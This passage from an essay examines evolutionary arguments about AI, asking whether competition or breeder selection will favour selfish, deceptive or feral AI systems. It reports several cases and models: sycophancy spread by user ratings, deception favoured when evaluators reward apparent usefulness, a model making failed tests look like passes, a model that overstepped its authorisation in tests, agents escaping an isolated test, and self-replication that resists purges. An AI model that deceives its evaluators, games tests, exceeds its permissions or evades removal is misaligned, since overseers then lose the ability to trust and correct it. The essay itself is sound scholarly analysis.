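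The way a model's refusals fail can also suggest how it acquired them. If it learned to refuse as part of a human outlook, it should refuse whatever people would recognise as the same wrong, including a fraudulent letter in verse or one that asks for a "processing charge" instead of a release fee. If its refusals depend on the word "pensioners" or on the usual phrasing of such requests, they more likely come from the examples that earned rewards. And if the refusals change when a company changes its scoring, but the model can still explain exactly why the letter is a fraud, then reward was maintaining the refusals and not the understanding.

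These tests may not give a simple answer. Reward can only strengthen responses that a model already produces, and what else it strengthens along with them seems to depend on connections in human text. It may therefore make no sense to ask how much of a refusal is due to reward and how much to human text, just as it makes no sense to ask how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. We can still ask how a model's behavior would change if one of them changed. If developers come to rely more on reward for completing long tasks and less on human writing, models may still use human moral vocabulary while their conduct depends increasingly on what earns reward in those tasks.

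## Blind selection, breeding and the prediction of selfish AI

Hendrycks predicts that AI systems will become selfish. His prediction is about which systems will spread once companies and governments compete to use them, and it doesn't depend on how developers train any particular model. It has roughly four premises.

The first premise is that competition will lead companies to hand more work to AI agents, which will be cheaper and faster than employees. Companies will let them write advertisements, then plan whole campaigns, and eventually make strategic decisions. Managers will stop checking the agents' work after months without a mistake, and companies and armies that hold back will lose ground to those that don't. The second premise, that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions, is plausible for some populations, such as agents that people edit and copy.

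The third premise is that natural selection usually favours selfishness. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an individual's own information at the expense of others, whatever the individual intends. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers are then ready to mate again sooner. Hendrycks also argues that the usual exceptions, such as kinship and reciprocity, won't extend to relations between humans and much more capable machines. Finally, he expects selection to overpower developers' efforts to make AI safe. Software can go through many generations in one human lifetime, and a developer who builds unselfish agents can't stop others from building selfish ones. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, and that people could lose control of their future if those agents are also more intelligent than humans.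 He doesn't think this is inevitable, and he proposes ways to prevent it.

To see how selfishness might spread, suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the options of the first and more, so Hendrycks expects it to do better. That depends on enforcement. If a breach earns $100,000 and the fine is $1 million, breaking the law pays when regulators catch one breach in twenty, because the expected fine is only $50,000. It stops paying once they catch more than one in ten. Buyers may also avoid the second agent, since an agent willing to deceive inspectors might deceive its owner too.

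His example of an agent built into a company's daily operations is harder to dismiss. Such an agent is more trouble to switch off than a standalone one, so it is more likely to be running a year later. This can happen without anyone breaking a law or the agent wanting anything.

The last premise is the most doubtful. Hendrycks supports it with the history of AI. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect, whereas later programs taught themselves to play, and language models have acquired abilities that nobody planned. Developers did give up transparency for performance, so this history shows that competition can erode one safety property. But it doesn't show that competition favours selfishness, because a system can become harder to understand without becoming more selfish.

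### From minimal to blind selection

Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. In his second premise it means anything that satisfies Lewontin's conditions, including planned breeding, but in his third it means only blind selection, in which no agent does the selecting. Lions evolved by blind selection, which is the main source of animals' drive to survive and gather resources. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but they think it is decisive for what selection produces.

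Their main example is dog breeding, which meets Lewontin's conditions. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people decide which dogs breed and often kill those that attack humans. Breeders who wanted fighting dogs got aggressive ones, so the outcome of this kind of selection depends on what the breeders want.

Boudry and Friederich think it is misleading to describe a cocker spaniel's genes as cunningly manipulating people into breeding more spaniels, when we already know that people like floppy ears. Such descriptions are useful mainly when no one is doing the selecting.

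They consider AI systems domesticated in the biologist's sense that people control their reproduction. People decided to build GPT-5; GPT-4 didn't produce it by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. People also try to weed out systems that seem deceitful or hungry for power. But domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since an army could breed them for lethality.

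The objection is fair, and it defeats the argument as Hendrycks states it. But breeders also get results they never wanted. People bred pugs for flat faces, and many pugs now struggle to breathe because of that deliberate choice, not because of blind selection. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for a related process, in which owners kept their best animals and over generations changed the breed without planning to. So choosing AI systems doesn't guarantee that people will like what they get, especially when each company or customer chooses for its own reasons.

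Boudry and Friederich answer this worry with the examples of aviation and nuclear power. Flying has become much safer over decades of fierce competition between airlines. Passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it, and an airline that neglects it can fail, as Pan Am did after the 1988 bombing of one of its planes over Lockerbie exposed security lapses. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although critics expected competition between providers to make it less safe.

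These cases show that competition doesn't always make technology more dangerous. How far they apply to AI depends on who is harmed when something goes wrong. An unsafe airline kills its own customers, so passengers have good reason to avoid it. When a swindler uses an assistant to write fraudulent letters to pensioners, the swindler is the customer, and the victims have no say in which assistant he uses. An assistant that helps with the fraud is then more attractive to its customer, so safety has to come from the law or from the developer. Both industries also learned a lot from accidents, which is possible only if people are still able to learn after an accident.

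AI also differs from nuclear power technically. Boudry and Friederich point out that a nuclear regulator can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as loss of coolant, whereas a general-purpose AI can fail or be misused in ways that nobody has listed. Engineers also understand how reactors work far better than how language models work. But traditional plant breeders knew nothing about DNA either, and they occasionally bred a poisonous potato by accident. Such ignorance makes breeding riskier, but it doesn't make the selection blind, and there is no obvious reason why the resulting accidents should tend towards selfishness in particular.

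They do accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's conclusion. If AI systems competed for survival and reproduction over many generations without human supervision, we should expect them to resist being switched off. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes nearly the same position. It describes present language models as essentially helpful, but argues that agents selected for reproducing independently could evolve values that conflict with ours. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how likely AI systems are to start evolving without human supervision, and how much can go wrong before they do.

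### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 the journal *PNAS* published a warning about "evolvable AI" by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and people gradually lose control. This is roughly the distinction between breeder and blind selection, so they avoid Hendrycks's mistake.

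In ecosystem scenarios, they argue, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating and parasitism, even among very simple things. One of their examples is Tierra, a program that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, in which short pieces of code copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Ray started it with an ancestor of 80 instructions. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' instead. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary by the biologists' institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. These cases show that dangerous evolution doesn't require superhuman AI, but they don't show that it is close, since Tierra's organisms could copy themselves from the start and never left the computer.

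Their objection to the comparison with dogs is more original. Farmers bred animals for milk, meat or wool, and none of these traits helps an animal escape human control. Developers breed AI systems for cognitive ability, the trait that lets people control other species, so on this view each successful round of breeding weakens the developers' control.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that greater ability doesn't bring a wish to escape. Developers have improved chess programs for decades. The programs now easily beat the best human players but are no harder to control. A condensed version of his reply appeared in *PNAS*, and Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) made the same case to a wider public in May.

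The chess example shows that ability can grow without any motive to resist, but that is only half of what Boudry needs. Müller and colleagues worry mainly about the means to resist, which a program can gain from skill at finding weaknesses in computer systems but not from skill at chess. They do overstate the contrast with animals, though. Breeders selected dogs for tameness directly, and sheepdogs are both clever and unusually obedient. Ability and controllability can increase together if breeders select for both and can measure both. AI developers may find these traits harder to measure than shepherds did, because an AI system, unlike a sheepdog, could become better than the people selecting it at judging systems of its kind.

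Müller and colleagues also object that the comparison with domestication presumes central control. Anyone can modify a model whose parameters are public. Even if its developer selected for docility, platforms may later favour versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may favour versions that evade filters. Boudry answers that breeding does not require central control. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, each with their own preferences, produced today's crops and breeds. Such varied preferences also make it less likely that all AI systems will develop the same character.

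He is right that this isn't blind selection. But the comparison with blind selection was meant to show whether selfish or harmful traits will spread, and deliberate selection can spread them too, as when a criminal picks the most deceptive of ten models. Variety among breeders isn't always reassuring either. If 99 developers breed only harmless systems and the hundredth breeds one that attacks hospitals, hospitals are attacked even though nearly all the systems are harmless.

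### Judging a system by its conduct

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) mainly stress a different problem. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, or "phenotype", and behavioural tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that all breeding relied on phenotype until recently. People chose good-natured dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes.

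The risk is much larger with AI, though, because a fault that the developer misses is present in every copy of the model, rather than in a single dog. If a model does nothing terrible in 10,000 varied test requests, testers can be about 95% confident that its rate of terrible responses is below 3 in 10,000. If the model then answers a million similar requests a day, that still allows for up to 300 terrible responses daily. A capable model might also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which dogs are not known to do.

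*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) examines a breeder scenario in which such misjudgements accumulate. AI programs design their own successors, and people decide how much computing power each successor receives. A successor may have little in common with its parent, and no design recurs, so Harris replaces the random mutations of biological models with a branching tree of designs.

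Fitness need not rise in such a process. If each program has only one possible successor, and every successor is worse than the last, people have nothing better to choose. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of successors as fit as itself. Without the second condition, a very fit program might produce only successors that are poor designers.

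Selection can favour deceptive programs even when people control reproduction throughout and none of them wants to be deceived. Suppose evaluators award computing power according to how useful a program seems, which is its actual usefulness plus the amount by which it misleads them. A program with a usefulness of 7 that misleads no one scores 7. A program with a usefulness of 6 that adds 2 points by deception scores 8 and gets more computing power. Over time, selection favours programs that are both useful and deceptive.

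This is a better argument than Hendrycks's for worrying about competition among domesticated systems, because it doesn't need blind selection. But it assumes that deception always adds to the score. If evaluators catch deceivers often enough and give them nothing, deception lowers fitness on average. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the advantage of flattering an evaluator. But AI systems can cheat on objective tests too. The model that Anthropic trained on programming tasks learned to make failed tests look like passes. Harris's model also leaves out communication between AI systems, and the possibility that they change how they design successors in response to what people do.

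Harris also concludes that if there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be for people, AI systems can reach the highest possible fitness and still cause a catastrophe. A system could score perfectly on everything its breeders measure and still do enormous damage in a rare situation they never tested.

Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They infer that, since the possible damage includes the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome experts consider possible. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for fear of blood clots, although Covid caused far more of them. The declaration also doesn't support the inference, because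 it covers only cost-effective measures, and judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires considering its costs. And precaution is a reason to act under uncertainty, so it isn't evidence that feral AI is near.

The two sides are closer in practice than their tone suggests, since Boudry also wants to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings until someone can measure where one ends and the other begins. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, not only the model, to see whether it has become able to evolve.

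### What present selectors favour

If AI systems are under breeder selection, their character depends on what the breeders reward. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when the reward is popularity. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then simulated an audience of twenty people with different personal histories, who each chose between the two. In the simpler of two training methods, El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the version that most of the audience preferred and discarded the other.

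They compared the trained models with the originals on new material. A model that hadn't improved would win half of these contests. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for false or misleading claims. The table gives the results for the simpler method.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Dishonest texts before training | Dishonest texts after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
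| Sales | Llama | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |

Dishonesty increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour. Across all the measures and both training methods, the models' behaviour got worse in 18 of 20 comparisons. Real people seem to share some of the simulated audience's tastes. In a separate test of sales pitches, they preferred those of a trained Llama model in 520 of 925 comparisons.

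The changes are smaller than the paper's headline figures suggest. El and Zou say that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from differently trained versions of Llama. In the version with the 6.3% sales gain, the share of pitches that were deceptive rose by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41%. No measure changed by as much as four percentage points.

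The results also don't show that the audience liked the dishonesty itself. Qwen's sales pitches were misleading over 50% more often, but won almost no extra customers. Llama won more contests on social media while spreading less disinformation. The audience may have liked something that often accompanied the false claims, such as confidence or vivid detail. If so, a developer could penalise the claims and keep most of the appeal.

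A commercial product has shown a similar effect. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The following month, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users in a trial had seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it even though a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

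Users' ratings thus favoured a trait that users didn't want once they recognised it. The flattery might even count as selfish in Hendrycks's sense, because it helped the model to spread at the users' expense. Boudry and Friederich would say that calling it selfish adds nothing to the explanation, and here they seem right. People gave high ratings to replies that pleased them, and training made such replies more common. People also withdrew the update, and they did so quickly because the flattery was obvious, but a milder form might have stayed.

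Developers also reject systems for their conduct before release. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release it, so this is a clear case of a breeder selecting against the kind of trait that Hendrycks expects competition to favour.

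It is only one case, and it doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if a competitor had been about to release something better. A shelved model can also leave descendants, because the company may continue training it or reuse the methods that produced it. If the next version passes the same tests, it may respect its limits, or it may overstep them only in situations the tests don't cover. Still, anyone who claims that the market already selects blindly has to explain why the company held the model back.

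### Could AI systems go feral?

To go feral, AI systems would have to reproduce outside human control. An agent would need to obtain computing power, copy itself onto it, keep the copy running and avoid removal long enough to make further copies. Natural selection would also require the copies to differ in ways that they passed on.

Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they broke into computers and installed copies there. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on the separate steps that replication would require, and its results broadly show that models are getting better at these steps in controlled settings. These results fall far short of showing that a model could maintain a population of copies while people were trying to delete it.

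We also can't take human control for granted. Boudry describes AI evolution so far as "total domestication". But in August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July, during a test in which they were supposed to be isolated. Escaping a test is not the same as reproducing outside human control, but the incident shows that people can control which systems get built and still fail to control what those systems do, which might include reproducing.

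Attempts to remove a feral population could make it harder to remove. Boudry accepts this argument from his opponents, who compare it to the way antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose there are 1,000 copies of an agent, 10 of which are good at hiding. A purge removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of those that hide. About 10 ordinary copies and 5 hidden ones survive, so the share that hides rises from 1% to about a third. If the survivors multiply, the next purge will remove a smaller share of the population. This is why the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports a recommendation that humans must have complete control over replication. But reducing 1,000 copies to 15 also gives defenders time to learn how the survivors hide.

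Boudry expects a long arms race and not a catastrophe. Computer viruses have been fighting antivirus software for decades without bringing down civilisation, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He thinks well-behaved AI systems could hunt down the feral ones. This is plausible for systems that are no more adaptable than today's viruses. It is less reassuring about systems that could redesign themselves after each defeat, and the fact that parasites seldom exterminate their hosts is little comfort to the individual hosts. (He mentions an exception himself: humans hunted several large mammals to extinction.)

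Feral dogs descend from animals bred to get on with people, and feral AI systems would likewise begin with whatever dispositions their developers had given them. How long those dispositions lasted would depend on whether they helped or hindered copying. Boudry and Friederich add that intelligent systems outside human control might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to chance. Selection would then no longer be blind, but whether that would be better for people would depend on those systems' goals.

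### Were humans bred too?

So far the comparison has been between AI systems, which people breed, and animals such as lions, which nobody bred. According to two anthropologists, humans were partly bred, as dogs were.

Christopher Boehm observed that hunter-gatherers in many parts of the world don't let anyone dominate the group. If a man tries to give orders or takes more than his share of the meat, the others mock him, then shun him, and in extreme cases kill him. Boehm argued in *Moral Origins* (2012) that humans evolved a conscience because groups treated bullies and cheats this way for many generations. People who could restrain themselves, and who felt bound by the group's rules, were more likely to survive and have children.

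Richard Wrangham makes a similar argument about aggression in *The Goodness Paradox* (2019). He distinguishes reactive aggression, such as lashing out at an insult, from proactive aggression, which is planned. Humans show little reactive aggression. In 2006 Wrangham and colleagues estimated that chimpanzees attack members of their own group hundreds of times as often as people do in small-scale societies, though the human figures came from very few communities. Killings were about equally common in the two species. Wrangham argues that language let our ancestors plot together, so several men could kill a violent one at little risk to themselves. He thinks this gradually removed hot-tempered men and left people who were calm but still capable of a planned execution.

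Such selection could work even if executions were rare. Suppose groups killed the most aggressive 1% of men in each generation before they had children, and that 40% of the variation in aggressiveness was heritable. Average aggressiveness would then fall by about 0.005 standard deviations per generation (a standard deviation measures how widely a trait varies). After 1,000 generations, or about 25,000 years, it would have fallen by more than five standard deviations, provided that heritable variation didn't run out and aggressive men had no compensating advantage. These assumptions are generous, since an aggressive man may have fathered several children before he was killed. The mechanism could therefore have been strong enough, but the calculation isn't evidence that it operated.

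The best-known evidence that selection against aggression works comes from foxes. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms only for tameness towards people. His colleague Lyudmila Trut, who worked with him and continued the experiment after his death, reported that only 4 or 5% of males and about 20% of females were allowed to breed. By the tenth generation 18% of the pups belonged to the tamest class, which whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, and by the twentieth 35% did. Pups from the tame line were tame even when other foxes reared them. The researchers also bred a second line for aggression, and it became more aggressive. On the same assumption about heritability, selection this strict would act more than a hundred times as fast as the executions in the example above.

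Some tame foxes also had white patches, curly tails or floppy ears, although nobody had selected for these. Many domestic animals have similar features, which biologists call the domestication syndrome. In 2014 Adam Wilkins, Wrangham and Tecumseh Fitch suggested that selection for tameness might cause these features by weakening the neural crest, a group of cells in the embryo that contributes to the adrenal glands as well as to pigment, ears and jaws. Wrangham also sees signs of the syndrome in modern humans, whose faces and brow ridges are smaller than those of earlier people.

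Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged this account in 2020. Belyaev's foxes descended from animals that Canadian fur farmers had been breeding since the late nineteenth century, and some of those already had white patches and friendly temperaments. Few domestic species show the whole syndrome, and researchers don't agree on which traits belong to it. In Trut's 1999 figures, a white star on the head appeared in about 12% of tame foxes and 0.7% of others, but floppy ears were very rare in both groups (0.23% and 0.17%). Defenders of the experiment reply that it doesn't matter that the traits already existed, because their frequency changed.

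Nobody doubts that Belyaev's selection made the foxes tamer, but the dispute weakens the evidence about humans. If tameness doesn't reliably bring a set of physical changes, smaller faces are a poor sign that our ancestors became tamer, and diet or climate could explain them instead. Bonobos raise another difficulty, because they are much less aggressive than chimpanzees but nobody has seen them plan executions. A species can evidently become more peaceful without executions. Wrangham's account is a serious hypothesis, but its support is rather indirect.

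If he and Boehm are partly right, people's choices helped shape human morality long before anyone bred dogs. This selection was closer to Darwin's unconscious selection than to deliberate breeding, because the men who killed a bully wanted to be rid of him and weren't thinking about the next generation. But they did decide, for reasons they could have explained, who would live to have children. The shopkeeper's honesty may owe something to such decisions, so we can't conclude that AI systems are unable to acquire moral dispositions simply because people, rather than nature, selected them.

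Being selected by one's own kind, however, differs greatly from being selected by another. Hunter-gatherers selected one another. Anyone who condemned a bully could be condemned in turn, so each person had a reason to support rules that he could live under himself. The foxes that Belyaev bred in Novosibirsk didn't select their breeders, and AI systems don't decide which developers stay in business. A breeder can therefore select for conduct that serves only the breeder. Belyaev's foxes became gentle with people, which didn't require them to be considerate towards other foxes. Similarly, an assistant that developers selected purely for pleasing its users might write a fraudulent letter for a swindler.

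People judging other people also know better what to look for than developers judging AI systems. They can often guess a neighbour's motives by asking what their own would be, and they watch him for decades, in good times and bad, while he can't tell which occasions will affect their judgement. Developers have months at most, and the system they are judging may not work as they do. Even among humans, groups that punish what they can see will favour people who hide their misdeeds as well as people who don't commit them, and the executioners Wrangham describes conspired in secret themselves.

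The comparison also depends on whether the selectors remain more powerful than those they select. In Boehm's account, would-be tyrants failed because no man was ever so strong that a group of ordinary men with weapons couldn't overcome and punish him. Dog breeders have had a similar advantage over dogs. Developers have it over AI systems for now, but they are selecting for the abilities that could reduce it. The objection that Müller and colleagues raised against the comparison with dogs therefore applies to the comparison with our ancestors too.

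## Whether the conditions that favoured cooperation exist for AI systems

A band of hunter-gatherers could restrain a bully because he couldn't defeat all the others together and needed them to hunt. Most of the mechanisms that favoured cooperation among humans depend on similar conditions, such as people meeting again, hearing about each other's conduct or being able to find another partner. Hendrycks argues that such conditions won't hold between people and AI systems that far surpass them.

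Reciprocity benefits someone only while the other party can return the favour. People seldom exchange favours with ravens, and Hendrycks thinks a vastly more capable AI system would have as little to gain from exchanging them with us. AI systems might still reciprocate with each other and favour each other as kin, and a group of them might do better without human members who contributed nothing. The mechanisms that made people kind to their neighbours could therefore make AI systems kind only to other AI systems. Hendrycks puts more hope in well-designed training objectives, an artificial conscience, and coalitions and regulators that stop any one system from taking over.

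Reciprocity can survive a large gap in ability. In parts of Africa, small birds called honeyguides lead people to wild bees' nests, and the people take the honey and leave wax for the birds. In 2016, Claire Spottiswoode, Keith Begg and Colleen Begg reported that honey-hunters in Mozambique more than tripled their chance of finding a nest this way if they used their traditional call to the birds instead of other sounds. People are far more intelligent than honeyguides but still benefit from cooperating with them because the birds know where the nests are. But the partnership has faded where people can easily get other sugar. An advanced AI system might similarly need people to maintain power stations or explain what customers want, but only until it found a substitute.

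Economists would add that trade can benefit even someone who is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can design 100 parts or check 10 machines, and a person can design one part or check two machines. In the time the AI system takes to check two machines, it could design 20 parts. If it gives the person five designs in return for checking them, both gain. But this assumes that the system's time is scarce. If it can cheaply run another copy of itself to check the machines, it gains much less from the person's help, and it might gain more by taking over the resources the person lives on. Hendrycks's argument therefore depends on both how capable AI systems are and how cheaply they could replace human help.

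Boudry and Friederich agree that altruism evolves only in special circumstances when nobody is choosing what breeds. But they point to domestication, where sheepdogs help shepherds without being related to them. AI systems could likewise help people without kinship or reciprocity, as long as people can still select them.

### Relatedness among identical copies

Among AI systems, kinship looks like the most powerful mechanism for cooperation. A company may run a million identical copies of its assistant at once. If their relatedness (r) is 1, Hamilton's rule (rb > c) seems to favour any help whose benefit to the recipient (b) exceeds the loss to the helper (c).

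But r doesn't measure overall similarity. It measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the heritable variant that makes the helper help. If q is the share of the population that carries the variant, and Q is the recipient's chance of carrying it, then

r = (Q − q)/(1 − q)

For a rare variant, q is close to 0 and a carrier's full sibling has it about half the time, so r is about 1/2. If half of a million assistants run a model that helps others and the other half run one that doesn't, q is 0.5. If the helpers recognise each other and help nobody else, Q and r are both 1. If 80% of those they help are helpers, Q is 0.8 and r is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. If they help assistants at random, Q is 0.5 and r is 0, even though each helper has about half a million identical copies.

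If all the assistants run the helpful model, Q and q are both 1, and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. There is no variation left, so selection can't favour helping over anything else. The copies may go on helping each other, but the reason has to lie in how developers trained the model.

Hamilton's b and c are also measured in offspring, and an instance (one running copy of a model) usually has none. An instance might spend half its time helping another finish a spreadsheet. If the company sets the number of copies according to total demand for the model, the help may not change that number, and then b and c are both zero. If customers are pleased and the company runs more copies, the benefit goes to every instance, including any that refused to help.

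Selection could still favour helpfulness between models. If developers tested teams of agents and kept the model whose teams did best, they would favour models whose instances worked well together. An animal's cells cooperate for a similar reason. They descend from one fertilised egg, and nearly all of them can pass on their genes only through the animal's eggs or sperm. Cancer can develop when a mutation lets some cells multiply in ways that harm the rest. But sharing all one's genes doesn't guarantee self-sacrifice. Many aphids reproduce by cloning, yet only a small minority of species have soldiers that risk their lives for the colony.

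Copies might also cooperate because they can reason about each other. Suppose two players play a game once, and each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 3. A model that knew its partner was an exact copy in the same situation might conclude that both would make the same choice, so each would get either 2 or 1. It would then have a reason to cooperate even without past selection for cooperation. This reason weakens if the copies have different instructions or memories, as they usually do.

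Kin selection is also unlikely to make AI systems favour people. Hendrycks points out that people are more closely related to cows than to AI systems, but the real obstacle is that a person helped by an assistant doesn't normally carry the variant that made it helpful. The variant may still spread if the person prefers that assistant and uses more copies of it, but it then spreads because of the person's choice.

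### Evolved robots and self-copying programs

Researchers can test these mechanisms by creating the conditions for them. In 2011, Markus Waibel, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller tested Hamilton's rule in simulated robots. A small neural network controlled each robot, and the strengths of its connections served as the robot's genes. Groups of eight robots pushed pieces of food to a wall. A robot could keep the benefit of a piece or share it with the other seven, and robots with more food left more offspring.

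Waibel and colleagues combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and ran each combination 20 times for 500 generations. At a ratio of 0.25, Hamilton's rule predicts that sharing will spread at a relatedness of 0.5 but not at 0. The rule's predictions were accurate across the combinations, even though single mutations could have large effects on the robots' behaviour, which simple versions of the theory don't allow for.

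So kin selection doesn't require living organisms. But the experimenters set the relatedness, the benefit of sharing and the link between food and offspring. Nobody has shown that anything sets the equivalents for a family of language models at values that would favour helping.

Two years earlier, Sara Mitri, Floreano and Keller had described an experiment in which robots competed for food. Groups of ten searched an arena that also contained poison, which looked the same as food from a distance. Robots could flash a blue light, which they did at random at first. Because successful robots gathered round the food, blue light was a good sign of where it was, and other robots evolved to follow it. But there wasn't room at the food for all ten. Robots that attracted competitors did worse, so the robots soon evolved to flash less near food. They never stopped entirely, because as the light became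 less informative, fewer robots followed it and flashing did less harm.

In an experiment that Floreano, Mitri, Keller and Stéphane Magnenat published in 2007, groups of closely related robots evolved reliable signals, while unrelated robots that competed individually sometimes evolved misleading ones. Calling this honesty and lying would be a stretch, because the robots had no concept of what another robot believed. But the robots had the same machinery in both cases, so the difference in their signals came from the conditions of selection.

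Ray's Tierra, the world of self-copying programs in which parasites evolved, also produced cooperation. Some hosts became immune to the parasites. Others used a parasite's processing time to copy themselves, and the parasites died out. This left a population of very similar programs, and new ones evolved that could reproduce only with the help of similar neighbours. Cheats just 27 instructions long then evolved, which placed themselves between two cooperating neighbours and took control as it passed from one to the other.

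Müller and colleagues cite Tierra for its parasites, but in these later stages cheating and cooperation each created an opening for the other.

### Reciprocity in long games

The political scientist Robert Axelrod showed in 1987 that reciprocity can evolve from random starting strategies. His strategies played a repeated game with 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for exploiting a cooperator, who got nothing. Each round has four possible outcomes, so the last three rounds have 64 (4³) possible histories. A strategy had a gene for its response to each history, plus six more genes to get it started. Axelrod let populations of 20 evolve for 50 generations against eight fixed opponents, which represented the entries in an earlier computer tournament.

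Most of the populations evolved something close to tit-for-tat. In 11 of 40 runs, they evolved strategies that did even better by exploiting one of the opponents. When Axelrod made the strategies play each other instead, cooperation declined at first because few of them returned it. After 10 to 20 generations, reciprocators became common enough to meet each other often, and cooperation recovered.

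In 2025 Richard Willis and colleagues ran a similar test with language models. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the same game, had the strategies turned into code, and let the three types compete. Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the test with four newer models in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Each match lasted 1,000 rounds. Populations of 12 players then evolved until only one type remained, through a Moran process in which successful players are more likely to be copied and each copy replaces another player.

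The table gives the percentage of 500 runs in which the aggressive type took over when the models had received a plain description of the game. "Mistakes" means each player's move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

| Model | Equal start | Equal start, mistakes | Two-thirds aggressive at start | Two-thirds aggressive at start, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
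| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |

Without mistakes, aggression did much worse than chance because the other strategies retaliated. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned about 1.08 points a round against its cooperative ones, which earned 3 points against each other. With mistakes, at least one player's move went wrong in about a fifth of rounds (1 − 0.9²), and much of the cooperative strategies' advantage disappeared. The study's highest figure for aggression, 77% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a disguised description of the game, is only ten points above chance, because aggressive players made up two-thirds of that population at the start.

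More careful thought did not favour cooperation in particular either. When the models criticised and rewrote their own strategies, the aggressive ones improved relative to the cooperative ones in all four cases. Claude's aggressive strategies earned 61% as much as its cooperative ones before the revision and 91% as much afterwards.

The models had instructions to be aggressive or cooperative, so these results mainly show which instructions score well in a long game between two players. In a 2025 study by Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, models played in evolutionary tournaments and explained their decisions, while the researchers varied how likely a match was to end after each round. Citing their analysis of 32,000 such explanations, Zúñiga Bolívar reports that Gemini models were more aggressive and OpenAI's more cooperative, much as in his own results.

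The conditions of these games are harder to find outside the laboratory. An assistant may talk to a customer only once, and another instance may handle the next conversation with no memory of the first. Records can substitute for memory if someone keeps them and makes them available. When a customer retaliates by leaving, the company bears the loss, not the assistant.

### Reputation, punishment and inherited advice

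Reputation could work better for AI systems than for people in one respect. If one copy of a model cheats, users have good reason to distrust the others, so a single news report can damage the reputation of a million copies. But AI systems can also escape a bad reputation more easily than a person can by moving to a new town. The developer can release a retrained model under a new name, and an anonymous agent can open another account.

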